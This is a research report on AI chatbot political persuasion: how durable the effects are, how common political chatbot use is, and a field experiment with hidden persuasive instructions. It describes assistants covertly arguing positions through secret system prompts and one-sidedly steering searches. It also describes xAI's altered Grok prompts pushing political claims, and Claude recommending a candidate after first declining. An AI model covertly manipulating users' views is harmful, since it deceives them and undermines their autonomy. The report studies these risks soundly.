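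Participants may also repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent, which would make effects look more durable than they are. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by presenting their second survey as an unrelated study.

Events between the surveys are harder to deal with. News reaches both groups, so it seldom creates a false difference between them, but it can hide a real one. Suppose that after a chat about a new tax, support for the tax is 55 in the persuaded group and 45 in the comparison group. Over the next few months, newspapers start supporting the tax. Support rises to 53 in the comparison group but only to 57 in the persuaded group, which has already heard most of the arguments. The measured effect has fallen from 10 points to 4, even though nobody has gone back to their earlier view.

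In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, only days after it happened. A second attempt took place between these conversations and the follow-up two months later.

### The shape of the decline

The one-month and ten-month results for policy attitudes don't fit a steady rate of decay. If 40 percent of the effect survived each month, the AI's 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 1.9 points. For 14 percent of the effect to remain after ten months, 82 percent would have to survive each month, about twice what the one-month follow-up found.

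The effect may instead have a part that fades quickly and a smaller part that lasts. Suppose 14 percent of the initial effect is permanent. For the total to fall to 40 percent in a month, the other 86 percent must shrink to 26, a loss of about 70 percent. If that part keeps shrinking at the same rate, the total will be about 22 percent after two months and 16 percent after three, and will then level off near 14 percent. This could happen if people soon forget most of the facts they read but remember one good argument, or keep a general sense that the policy is more sensible than they had thought.

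A decline that slows over time but leaves no permanent effect would fit the data equally well. Retention fell from about 40 percent at one month to about 14 percent at ten months, or to roughly a third. If it fell by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in delay, about 5 percent would remain after 100 months. We can't tell from two points in time which curve is right, which matters for whether small changes could build up over years.

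Differences between the studies may also explain part of the gap. The one-month follow-up covered only GPT-4o, while the ten-month follow-up mostly covered newer models instructed to provide information. The ten-month figure also includes some conversations from only five months earlier, and its confidence interval runs from 3 to 26 percent retention. Even 3 percent is hundreds of times what would remain under the steady decay in the example.

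AI's lead over human persuaders shrank too, from 5.6 points to 1.5. 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans', but the second figure is so uncertain that it could be a quarter. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that the AI's effects faded faster, though they had some reason to expect it. The AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to be less stable.

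### Why conspiracy beliefs seemed to last

In Costello and colleagues' experiment, average belief in the conspiracy theory changed by only 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. This result is very different from those for policies and candidates, and the evidence for it comes largely from one experiment whose data have needed correction.

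In June 2026 *Science* published a warning about the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello says none of the findings will change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan adds that he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, though he doesn't say whether these included a long follow-up.

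Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The first experiment, the only one with follow-ups, now includes 748 people instead of about 760. Their summary still reports an effect after two months. The 16.8-point effect may change somewhat, but the correction removed so few people that the error is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the results for conspiracy beliefs and policy attitudes.

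The effects on belief in conspiracy theories may have lasted because these theories make factual claims, which evidence can settle. The ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, attributes the effect of these conversations mainly to their factual content. But factual content can't fully explain why the effects lasted, because conversations full of facts were also the most persuasive on policy, and those effects faded. Ordinary fact-checks also change beliefs at first, then lose most of their effect within about two weeks.

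A better explanation may be that the chatbot answered each person's own reasons. Someone who believes in a plot because of one puzzling detail has less reason to believe in it once the chatbot explains that detail, and the explanation will still hold in two months. Opinions on policy seldom depend on a single fact. People weigh costs, fairness and their trust in the government, and a chatbot may only draw their attention to one of these for a while. Many participants in the policy experiments may also have started without a firm view.

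How long an effect lasts probably also depends on how often people hear opposing arguments. Anyone who follows the news will keep hearing both sides of a live political issue, but few people hear a new argument for a decades-old conspiracy theory every week. If this is right, belief in a stolen election should return toward its earlier level faster than belief in a conspiracy to kill Kennedy. The two-month result averages all the theories participants named, so it can't show whether this happens.

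Even a lasting change can be reversed. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that a later correction undid the increase in belief caused by chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories. The follow-ups in the table mostly measure how much of an effect remains when nobody deliberately argues against it, but a political campaign would usually face an opponent who does.

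### Advertisements and doorstep conversations

Persuasion that doesn't involve AI can also fade quickly. The classic evidence on advertising comes from *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* by Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011). During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, they randomly assigned when television ads for the incumbent, Rick Perry, would start in different parts of the state and how many would run. Daily telephone polls showed that the ads had a strong effect on voting preferences, but it had largely disappeared about a week later.

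A chatbot's effect on policy attitudes seems to last longer than the effect of the advertisements, with more than a third remaining after a month. But the advertisements concerned a candidate in the middle of a campaign, so the chats about Trump and Harris are a fairer comparison. The effect of those chats was small to begin with, and the best guess is that a quarter to a third of it remained after a month, though possibly none did. It is too early to conclude that chatbots can make campaign effects last.

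Some conversations between people have had more lasting effects. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to voters' homes in South Florida for conversations of about ten minutes. The canvassers encouraged voters to consider the point of view of someone who faces prejudice, partly by asking them to recall times when others had judged them. The voters' prejudice against transgender people fell, and the reduction lasted at least three months.

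This result seems to conflict with that of Hackenburg and colleagues, whose human persuaders had no detectable effect after ten months, but the studies differed in both the delay and the kind of conversation. Their persuaders argued about a policy with anonymous strangers in a text chat, while the Florida canvassers talked about personal experiences with people at the door. The canvassers used deep canvassing, which did poorly when language models used it. That result was for the immediate effect, though, and the technique's effect might start small but last longer.

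Personal conversations do not always have lasting effects either. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an experiment in which single conversations between Democrats and Republicans warmed feelings at first, but the effects had faded three months later.

For a campaign that has one conversation with each voter, timing may therefore matter as much as persuasive skill. The best available guess is that a chat that moves someone by 2.5 points on the eve of an election has three or four times as much effect on election day as the same chat a month earlier. Voters also hear the most from everyone else in the last days of a campaign.

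## Who talks to chatbots about politics when nobody pays them to?

Politics makes up a small share of conversations with chatbots, but a sizeable minority of voters have used a chatbot to find out about an election. Some weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, about one in 200 American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned elections or voting. On Election Day, more than one in 20 did. Most of these users wanted information, and very few asked how to vote.

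Survey experiments pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, including many who would never have started such a conversation themselves. The people who do start one may be easier or harder to persuade.

### What the records of conversations show

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. In the US, 5.75 percent of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a category that included following the news, academic research and finding government services. Only 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. The last figure is rough, because it would be only about 25 conversations even if all 250,000 came from the US, but such requests would still be rare after correcting for any plausible counting error.

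The shares had risen steeply by Election Day. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of US conversations that day were political, and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting. If Anthropic used the same definitions as in October, election conversations became about ten times as common and account for essentially all the growth in political ones. Most people still wanted facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Requests for help with comparing the options or making a choice were much more common when the conversation concerned a ballot measure or the election of a judge.

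Anthropic also publishes summary data on how people use Claude, called the Economic Index, which outsiders can analyse. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, used the data for April and May 2026. Politics was the main topic of about 0.5 percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation. Those that ended in advice or a recommendation made up about 0.015 percent of all US conversations, close to Anthropic's figure for requests about how to vote.

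The newsletter also estimated how much an election increases political conversation, by comparing eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. Between April and May, politics rose from about 0.4 to 0.5 percent of conversations in the May primary states and barely changed in the others. The primaries probably caused the rise, since only two of 210 topics increased more, though eight states is a small sample. The newsletter's extrapolation from Oregon, where turnout was highest, put politics at about 0.7 percent in November. Anthropic's Election Day figure was several times higher, but it covers only the peak day and uses a different definition.

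The largest study of ChatGPT gives no comparable number. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the study, a 2025 working paper by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard, based on 1.5 million conversations. The researchers sorted messages into 24 topics, and politics wasn't one of them. A question about a candidate would probably count as a search for specific information, like a question about any other person or event.

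Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, partly fills this gap with 4.30 million conversations that are open to researchers. They come from three collections, which cover 2023 to 2025:

- WildChat, from services that gave people access to ChatGPT if they agreed to the release of their conversations;
- LMSYS-Chat, from a website where people compare AI models;
- ShareChat, from conversations that users made public through a link.

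Zu counted a conversation as political if at least one of the user's messages concerned government or public power. Even a request for help with a complaint to a public agency counted. The shares of political conversations were 3.3, 3.9 and 18.7 percent. The last figure is probably so high because people tend to share conversations that others might find interesting. All three may be somewhat too high, because human coders disagreed with the software on 23 percent of the test messages it had labelled political.

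| Data | What counts | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, US, one week, published in mid-October 2026 | Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, same week | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic, same week | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Anthropic, US, Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Anthropic, same day | Elections or voting | Over 5% |
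| *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, April–May 2026 | Politics as the main topic | About 0.5% |
| Zu, WildChat | Any message about government or public power | 3.3% |
| Zu, LMSYS-Chat | Same | 3.9% |
| Zu, ShareChat | Same | 18.7% |

Much of the variation comes from different definitions of political conversation. Two figures are close to 0.5 percent by coincidence, since one counts conversations about elections and the other counts conversations mainly about politics of any kind. In Zu's WildChat data, elections and voting make up 4.8 percent of political conversations, or about 0.16 percent of all conversations. The narrow figures are better for estimating how many people a campaign could reach, and the broad ones are more relevant to the risk that a company might slant its chatbot's answers on tax or immigration.

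Anthropic's figures for the 2024 US election, quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, put election-related use at less than 0.5 percent of all Claude use, rising to just over 1 percent in the weeks before the vote. The totals include use by other companies' software, which seldom concerns elections, so these shares can't show how much political use of the Claude app has grown since. The kind of use seems to have changed less. Anthropic found that users asked for analysis or explanation in about two-thirds of election conversations during the week of the 2024 election.

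Requests for information can still help people decide how to vote. *'Who should I vote for?'*, a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to choose. Claude declined at first, but advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor after she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options. A Georgia voter asked ChatGPT which candidate in the state primary was the most libertarian, and it named one after being told to go by the candidates' voting histories. Software could reasonably label the second conversation a question about candidates' positions, so the 0.01 percent figure probably understates how often people use a chatbot to make up their minds.

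These conversations differ from those in a survey experiment, where a participant states an opinion and the chatbot argues against it or for a fixed position. Among the political messages Zu classified, 64.7 percent sought information, and 9.4 percent expressed an opinion or made an argument. In WildChat, only 8.2 percent of political conversations contained an explicit opinion, and these made up about one in 370 of all WildChat conversations.

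Zu also found that longer conversations were more often political. The share was 2.6 percent for WildChat conversations with one user message and 12.4 percent for those with eleven or more. Zu interprets this as people working through political problems with a chatbot. But one political message is enough for a conversation to count as political, and longer conversations have more chances to include one. If each message had an independent 2.6 percent chance of being political, about 25 percent of eleven-message conversations would count. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that people discuss politics at the length that experiments require.

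### From conversations to people

The same share of conversations can correspond to very different shares of people. Suppose 1,000 people each have 40 conversations with a chatbot in the month before an election, and 0.51 percent of these 40,000 conversations, or 204, concern the election. If nobody has more than one conversation about the election, about a fifth of the group has discussed it with a chatbot. If enthusiasts have ten each, only about 20 people, or 2 percent, have done so.

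Surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the time of the 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 32 percent of chatbot users had sought information relevant to their vote from a chatbot. They were equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, which implies that about 41 percent used chatbots at all. People may misremember what they asked, and "relevant to their vote" could include a general question about immigration. These conversations could still be a tiny share of all chatbot conversations if most people ask only once or twice.

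The US figures for 2026 are less direct because they measure plans, not use. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters by the firm Change Research, in which 15 percent planned to seek political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of color were the most likely to say so. Plans made six months before an election are a poor guide to behaviour. The actual share could be lower, because some people will forget, or higher, because others will turn to a chatbot when a long ballot puzzles them. Many more voters were likely to see AI-written summaries at the top of their search results. These can inform or mislead, but they aren't conversations, so experiments with chatbot conversations are weak evidence about their effects.

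In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that about half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. States United's *AI and Elections*, which cites this finding, also says that about four in ten adults use them to search for information. The photo caption in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, instead gives the share who search for information as about 42 percent of chatbot users, which would be only a fifth of adults. Either figure is an upper limit for people who look up politics this way, since most searches concern something else.

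Political use also varies by region. In WildChat, politics appeared in 5.8 percent of conversations from sub-Saharan Africa and 2.3 percent of those from North America. Zu suggests that chatbots may replace political information that is scarce, costly or censored. Where few people use chatbots, those who do may also be unusually interested in politics. In either case, results from British or American survey-takers could be a poor guide to these users.

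For some voters, a chatbot mostly replaces a search engine. Luettgau and colleagues compared the two with 2,858 UK participants, who used one or the other to research two of four issues, which included climate change and criminal justice. The chatbot raised belief in true claims and lowered belief in false ones about as much as the search engine did, even when the researchers had instructed it to be persuasive. This is reassuring about misinformation, but the study measured beliefs about facts. A chatbot could still change opinions by giving accurate facts that all favor one policy.

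### How selection changes the average effect

People who choose to use a chatbot differ from people who don't, and researchers call this difference selection into use. Hackenburg and colleagues recognised this problem in their paper on 19 language models. Velez and colleagues quote them as writing that perhaps the most important obstacle to AI persuasion is whether people would voluntarily keep up political discussions that demand effort outside a survey.

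Let *s* be the share of people who would choose to have a persuasive conversation. Let *C* be its average effect on them, and *N* the average effect it would have on everyone else. An experiment in which everyone must chat measures:

*s* × *C* + (1 − *s*) × *N*

When people can choose whether to chat, those who don't are unaffected, if we ignore anything they hear from those who do. The average effect across the population is then *s* × *C*.

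Suppose 10 percent of people would choose the conversation, and an experiment finds an average effect of 9.4 points, as in the large British study of policy opinions. Very different effects on the 10 percent would fit this result:

| | Effect on the 10% who would chat | Effect on the other 90% | Average if everyone must chat | Average if people choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willing users are harder to move | 4 points | 10 points | 9.4 points | 0.4 points |
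| Willing users are easier to move | 16 points | 8.7 points | 9.4 points | 1.6 points |

The experiment can't distinguish between the two rows, even though the effect on the population is four times as large in the second. Low uptake matters even more than the difference between users and non-users. In both rows, the effect on the population is much smaller than 9.4 points because 90 percent of people never have the conversation.

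A larger or reweighted sample wouldn't solve this. Researchers need to learn who would have chosen the conversation.

### Experiments that let people choose

Political scientists who studied television and campaign messages faced this problem long before chatbots. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed adding a third group to the usual experiment. Researchers randomly assign some people to receive the treatment, some to go without it, and some to choose for themselves.

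With the numbers in the first row of the table, average support for a policy might end at 45 in the control group, 54.4 in the group that must chat and 45.4 in the group that can choose. The choice group is 0.4 points above the control group, and only 10 percent of its members chatted, so the effect on willing users is 0.4 / 0.1, or 4 points. Willing users therefore contribute 0.4 points to the forced effect of 9.4. The other 9 points come from the remaining 90 percent, who must have moved 10 points on average.

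This calculation assumes that a conversation has the same effect on willing users whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it. It also needs a very large sample when few people choose the treatment. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error around the 0.4-point difference is about 2.6 points. Dividing both by 0.1 gives an estimate of 4 points with a margin of error of about 26 points, which is too imprecise to be useful.

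Researchers can do better by asking people what they would choose before assigning them to a condition. In some experiments for *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*, a book about partisan television news in the US, Arceneaux and Johnson (2013) let participants switch between political shows and entertainment. In others, they asked people which kind of programme they preferred and then assigned one at random.

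Partisan shows had weaker effects when participants could change the channel, partly because people who preferred entertainment watched less of them. When participants had no choice, the shows affected these people more than they affected people who preferred news. An experiment that forced everyone to watch would therefore have overestimated both how many people watch partisan news and how much it affects those who do.

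De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches in *Persuading the Enemy*. They first asked participants whether they would prefer Fox News, the left-leaning channel MSNBC or entertainment. They then randomly selected some participants to choose for themselves and assigned the others a programme. Because people don't always choose what they say they prefer, the researchers used the free-choice group to calculate how much such mismatches could change their results.

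In one study, partisan media could polarize regular viewers as well as people who would not normally watch. Programmes from the opposing side could also bring the groups closer together. This is less comforting than Arceneaux and Johnson's result because it means researchers can't assume a willing audience has already made up its mind.

The same approach would suit chatbot experiments. If researchers asked 2,000 people whether they would discuss an issue with a chatbot, and 10 percent said yes, there would be about 100 willing users in the persuasive-chat group and 100 in the control group. The margin of error for the effect on willing users would be about 8 points, which is still wide but much smaller than 26. Researchers could reduce it further by screening a larger pool and recruiting more willing users.

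Even this would probably overestimate ordinary use, because people in a paid survey have already set aside the time and are choosing between a political chat and whatever else the researchers offer. At home, they could also work, see friends or sleep. The most realistic test is to offer people a chatbot without paying them to use it and see who opens it.

### Are willing users easier or harder to persuade?

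People who follow politics closely have already heard many of the arguments and are better at resisting those they dislike, as Zaller argued. If they are the ones who bring up politics with chatbots, survey experiments overestimate the effect on real users. Velez and colleagues found some support for this in their openly persuasive chat about basic income, which seemed to have a smaller effect on people with stronger initial views. But they did this analysis after seeing the data, and the result depended on the statistical model.

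People may also become more partisan with chatbots when politics feels most important. Zu compared US conversations immediately before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. The result didn't greatly change how often Americans discussed politics with AI, but those who did expressed more opinions, more hostility and more extreme positions. Conversations outside the US showed no similar change. Someone who wants to vent about a result is probably hard to persuade, and persuading them after the election can't change how they voted in it.

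Undecided voters who ask for advice, by contrast, want an answer and have few firm opinions for the chatbot to overcome. One Democrat in the New York Times report faced 61 candidates for governor of California. He asked Claude to suggest those closest to his values, narrowed the field to two Democrats and filled in his ballot in less than half an hour. A Maryland voter said choosing candidates took him an hour with Claude, compared with about 20 hours at the previous election. A typical survey experiment could underestimate a chatbot's effect on voters like these, because many of its participants have no decision to make and no reason to trust the chatbot.

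The balance between these groups probably depends on the contest. Most voters know what they think of a presidential nominee, and party labels settle many of their other choices. But labels don't help voters choose between two Democrats in a primary, and many judicial elections don't have them. This fits Anthropic's finding that people more often wanted help deciding in low-profile races. A slanted chatbot would be more likely to change the result of a race for county judge than a presidential race, because voters have little other information about the candidates and a small number of votes can decide it.

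None of these voters was talking to a chatbot that a campaign had set up to persuade them. People who open a campaign's chatbot or answer its text messages might already support the campaign. A company that slanted its own assistant would have to wait for users to raise politics or find a natural way to bring it up. Such opportunities were rare even on the platform that Velez and colleagues paid people to use.

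## What happened when a chatbot argued covertly for eight weeks?

In a field experiment in August and September 2026, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot secretly argue against its users' views on universal basic income for eight weeks. This moved those views by only 0.034 SD on average. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people from the same sample by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. Only about half of the covert group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and even they moved much less than people who had the open conversation.

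### The worry about slanted assistants

A chatbot normally works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and users usually don't see. The company could add a few sentences to this prompt and change what millions of people read about a political topic without telling them.

The best-known example involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On May 14, 2025, Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that echoed Musk's posts. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) quotes a reply that explained a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite and then moved on to South Africa. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck got a similar answer after sharing a photo from a dog show and asking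 whether it was true.

xAI said that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Three months earlier, it had blamed an employee for an instruction that briefly kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

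The change in May was so clumsy that users noticed within hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* predicted that later attempts would be subtler. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. They found that the company had repeatedly adjusted the public version in favor of conservative talking points, sometimes after Musk complained about its answers.

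Companies can therefore slant a chatbot's answers, but it is harder to tell whether this changes users' minds. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which voters who discussed a policy with a deliberately steered model moved 3.5 points towards its position. Without steering, the same models had no detectable effect. But the researchers had every voter discuss a policy with a chatbot, which a company can't make its customers do.

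### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search, voice conversations and a memory of earlier chats. Users could also import their preferences and history from other chatbots. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless users switched to Claude Sonnet 5, which 28 percent did at least once during the eight weeks.

To find users, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, 4,423 people in all. After about four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 active participants entered the main experiment. The researchers sorted them into blocks of 20 people with similar views on basic income, similar use of the assistant and similar trust in it. Within each block, they randomly assigned nine people to the covert group, seven to the control group and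 four to the open-conversation group:

- The covert group (1,422 people) used the assistant with a hidden instruction to argue about basic income.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the ordinary assistant and had a neutral chat during the final survey.
- The open-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, but had an openly persuasive chat about basic income during the final survey.

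The researchers chose basic income because it fits into everyday conversations about jobs and money and because they expected people's views on it to be easy to move. The assistant argued against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents. For the few neutral participants, its side was chosen at random. The researchers counted movement towards the assistant's side as positive, so that successes in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out.

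The instruction was deliberately mild. The assistant could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when it fit naturally because the user was already discussing something like work, taxes or poverty.

When the researchers tested a first draft of the assistant's instructions on real opening messages, it raised basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when arguing for it but only 2 of 40 when arguing against it. They revised the wording until the rates were 30 and 23 percent in a larger test. The gap widened again in live use. After one week, 29 percent of people with the favorable version had encountered the subject, compared with 16 percent of those with the unfavorable one.

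The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. To create more openings, they added a lead story to the assistant's daily news digest on September 9 and suggested conversation starters on September 16. All three groups got the same stories and starters, so the comparison between them remained fair, but the researchers chose the material because it would help the assistant bring up basic income. Exposure had grown slowly before these additions, so a good part of the persuasion probably took place in the last three of the eight weeks.

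### How much got through

The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations. About 60 percent of the group saw at least one mention, but only 44 percent had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. The group averaged 1.2 such conversations per person over the whole period.

This was partly because the assistant passed up openings to bring up basic income. Participants had about 64 conversations each, and software classified about 18 of them as containing an opening. The assistant used only 11 percent of those. The software may have counted too many, since by another count economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations and everyday money and work topics in 4.5 percent. If those were the only real openings, the assistant used about half of them. A less cautious assistant could have raised the subject more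 often, though probably not in most conversations.

Other political subjects would have offered even fewer chances. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent.

The researchers measured views on basic income by combining the answers to three questions into one index. About 81 percent of each group answered the final survey, so differences in dropout are unlikely to explain the results.

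| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95 percent confidence interval | About 0 to 0.069 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Effect in points on a five-point scale | About 0.05 | 0.49 |
| People in a hundred who changed sides | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
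| Increase in ratings of "trying to persuade" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The researchers had predicted its direction and preregistered a one-sided test, which gave a 2.5 percent probability that chance alone would produce an effect this large. A two-sided test, which also allows for covert persuasion backfiring, would give 5 percent, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

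The top of the interval matters more for judging the risk than whether the effect is exactly zero. Even an effect at the top, 0.069 SD, would be only a fifth of what one open conversation achieved. The figures of 1 and 21 people in a hundred are less reliable for comparison than the results in SD, because the researchers hadn't specified in advance how they would divide the answers into support and no support.

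### Few messages or weak ones?

If the covert effect was small only because few people received the argument, those who did receive it should have moved about as much as people in the open conversation. To check this, the researchers estimated the effect on the people reached (the complier average causal effect). Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points, which gives:

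0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

With unrounded figures, the estimated effect on the people the chatbot reached is 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. That is about a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation. The chatbot also reached only half the group, which cut the average effect roughly in half. Weaker persuasion therefore accounts for more of the tenfold gap than limited exposure does.

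This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed views only through conversations that argued the assigned side. Some conversations mentioned basic income in a more balanced way. If those also moved people, the right divisor would be closer to 60 percent, which would give an effect of about 0.06 SD and hardly change the conclusion.

The people the argument reached had about 2.7 persuasive conversations on average, so the effect of a single conversation may have been even smaller than 0.068 SD.

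Having more of these conversations didn't seem to increase the effect. The researchers replayed participants' earlier chats with the hidden instruction added, to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but the effect was no larger. The effect also didn't grow steadily over the weeks.

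This is good evidence that a few extra mentions don't bring the covert effect near 0.36 SD, but it can't rule out that the effect grows slowly. If every persuasive conversation added equally to the effect, each would add about 0.03 SD (0.034 / 1.21), and the top third would be only about 0.03 SD ahead of the bottom third. An experiment of this size would probably miss a difference that small.

The messages were probably weak partly because they were short, but length doesn't seem to fully explain it. Someone who had 2.7 conversations of 54 words each would have read about 150 words on basic income, not far short of the 212 in a typical open chat. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message produced about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. But those participants read the whole message at once and gave their opinion soon afterwards, while the covert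 group read a sentence or two at a time, often when trying to get help with something else.

### A stronger instruction on social media

An earlier test on the same platform had a larger effect. From July 21 to 29, Velez and colleagues randomly gave the 4,423 enrolled participants one of two versions of the assistant. Whenever a user brought up social media, one version argued that it benefits mental health, and the other gave a balanced account.

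This instruction was much more forceful than the one about basic income. The assistant was to make the strongest case it could, leave out the harms unless the user mentioned them, and steer web searches towards favorable evidence. The assistant was also supposed to encourage users to turn on web search if it was off.

While the instructions were active, the two groups differed by 0.17 SD on an index of five questions. This is five times the effect of the covert argument about basic income, even though the average includes people who never discussed social media. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and between 0.06 and 0.08 SD over the following weeks. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the test, it had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer statistically significant.

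A company that argued more forcefully than the basic income assistant might therefore persuade more people. However, the researchers hadn't preregistered this test. The comparison group also received a balanced account that included the harms of social media, so part of the 0.17 SD difference may come from that group becoming more worried.

The effect also came mainly from two beliefs: that too much social media harms young people's mental health, and that scientists agree it is harmful. Support for banning children under 16 from social media did not change significantly. Someone can learn that the evidence is more mixed than they thought and still want the ban, so the larger effect on beliefs doesn't mean that a forceful prompt would have changed views on basic income policy as much.

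### Fresh and faded effects

A difference in timing weakens the comparison between covert and open persuasion. People in the open-conversation group answered the questions about basic income immediately before and after their chat. Some people in the covert group had read their last argument weeks before answering, and much of its effect could have faded.

Velez and colleagues looked at this after seeing the data. Among the 24 percent of respondents who had a conversation with an opening to argue for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert instruction had an effect of 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 SD on those who had ever received the argument. Among people with an opening in the previous seven days, the effect was 0.059 SD. The effect seems to fade, but even the estimate for the last 24 hours is well below 0.36 SD.

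But the assistant used only about one opening in nine, so many people in the subgroup had probably read nothing about basic income that day. Suppose each person in the subgroup had one opening and 11 percent saw a new argument. To raise the average effect from 0.034 to 0.099 SD, that 11 percent would have had to move by about 0.6 SD more than everyone else, which is well above the effect of the open conversation.

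Recent messages seem unlikely to explain the whole increase, even though some people had several openings and the assistant may have used more of them by late September. People who have an opening on any given day also tend to use the assistant more, and the two estimates for this subgroup imply that about 70 percent had received the argument at some point, compared with 51 percent of all respondents. Chance could also explain much of the increase, since 0.099 has a margin of error of about 0.07.

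The analysis therefore doesn't measure how strong a covert message is just after someone reads it, but the social media test allows a rough estimate. About 58 percent of that test's effect remained after three weeks. If the typical argument about basic income was three weeks old and had faded at the same rate, its initial effect on the people it reached would have been about 0.12 SD (0.068 / 0.58). If only 40 percent remained, as in the one-month follow-up to the British experiments, the initial effect would have been 0.17 SD. On these assumptions, the gap for people who received the argument shrinks from fivefold to twofold or threefold.

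Measuring the open conversation's effect again later would have been a better check. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If 40 percent of the open conversation's effect had lasted until then, about 0.14 SD would have remained, roughly four times the covert effect at the end of the eight weeks. This may be the fairer comparison for an election, because a company can keep a hidden instruction in place until polling day, while a single conversation may have happened a month earlier.

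Participants' wish to please researchers could narrow the gap further, because the covert group had much less reason to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

### What users noticed

Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Both drops in willingness were more than three times as large, in SD, as the hidden instruction's effect on views about basic income.

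Covert persuasion could therefore hurt a company's business, but the evidence for this is weaker than the comparison suggests. The researchers treated these results as exploratory, and each was only just significant after they corrected for the number of questions. Trust in the assistant didn't fall measurably. The covert group sent about four fewer messages per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But participants needed ten conversations a week to earn their $4, so some who would otherwise have left may have stayed for the money.

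Arguing more openly would probably put off more users. The researchers took 437 opening messages from the covert group's conversations and generated a new reply to each, using the instruction to persuade openly. Software trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the covert reply higher in 67 percent of pairs. When the new reply didn't mention basic income, the scores didn't clearly differ, which suggests that the open argument itself made the replies less appealing.

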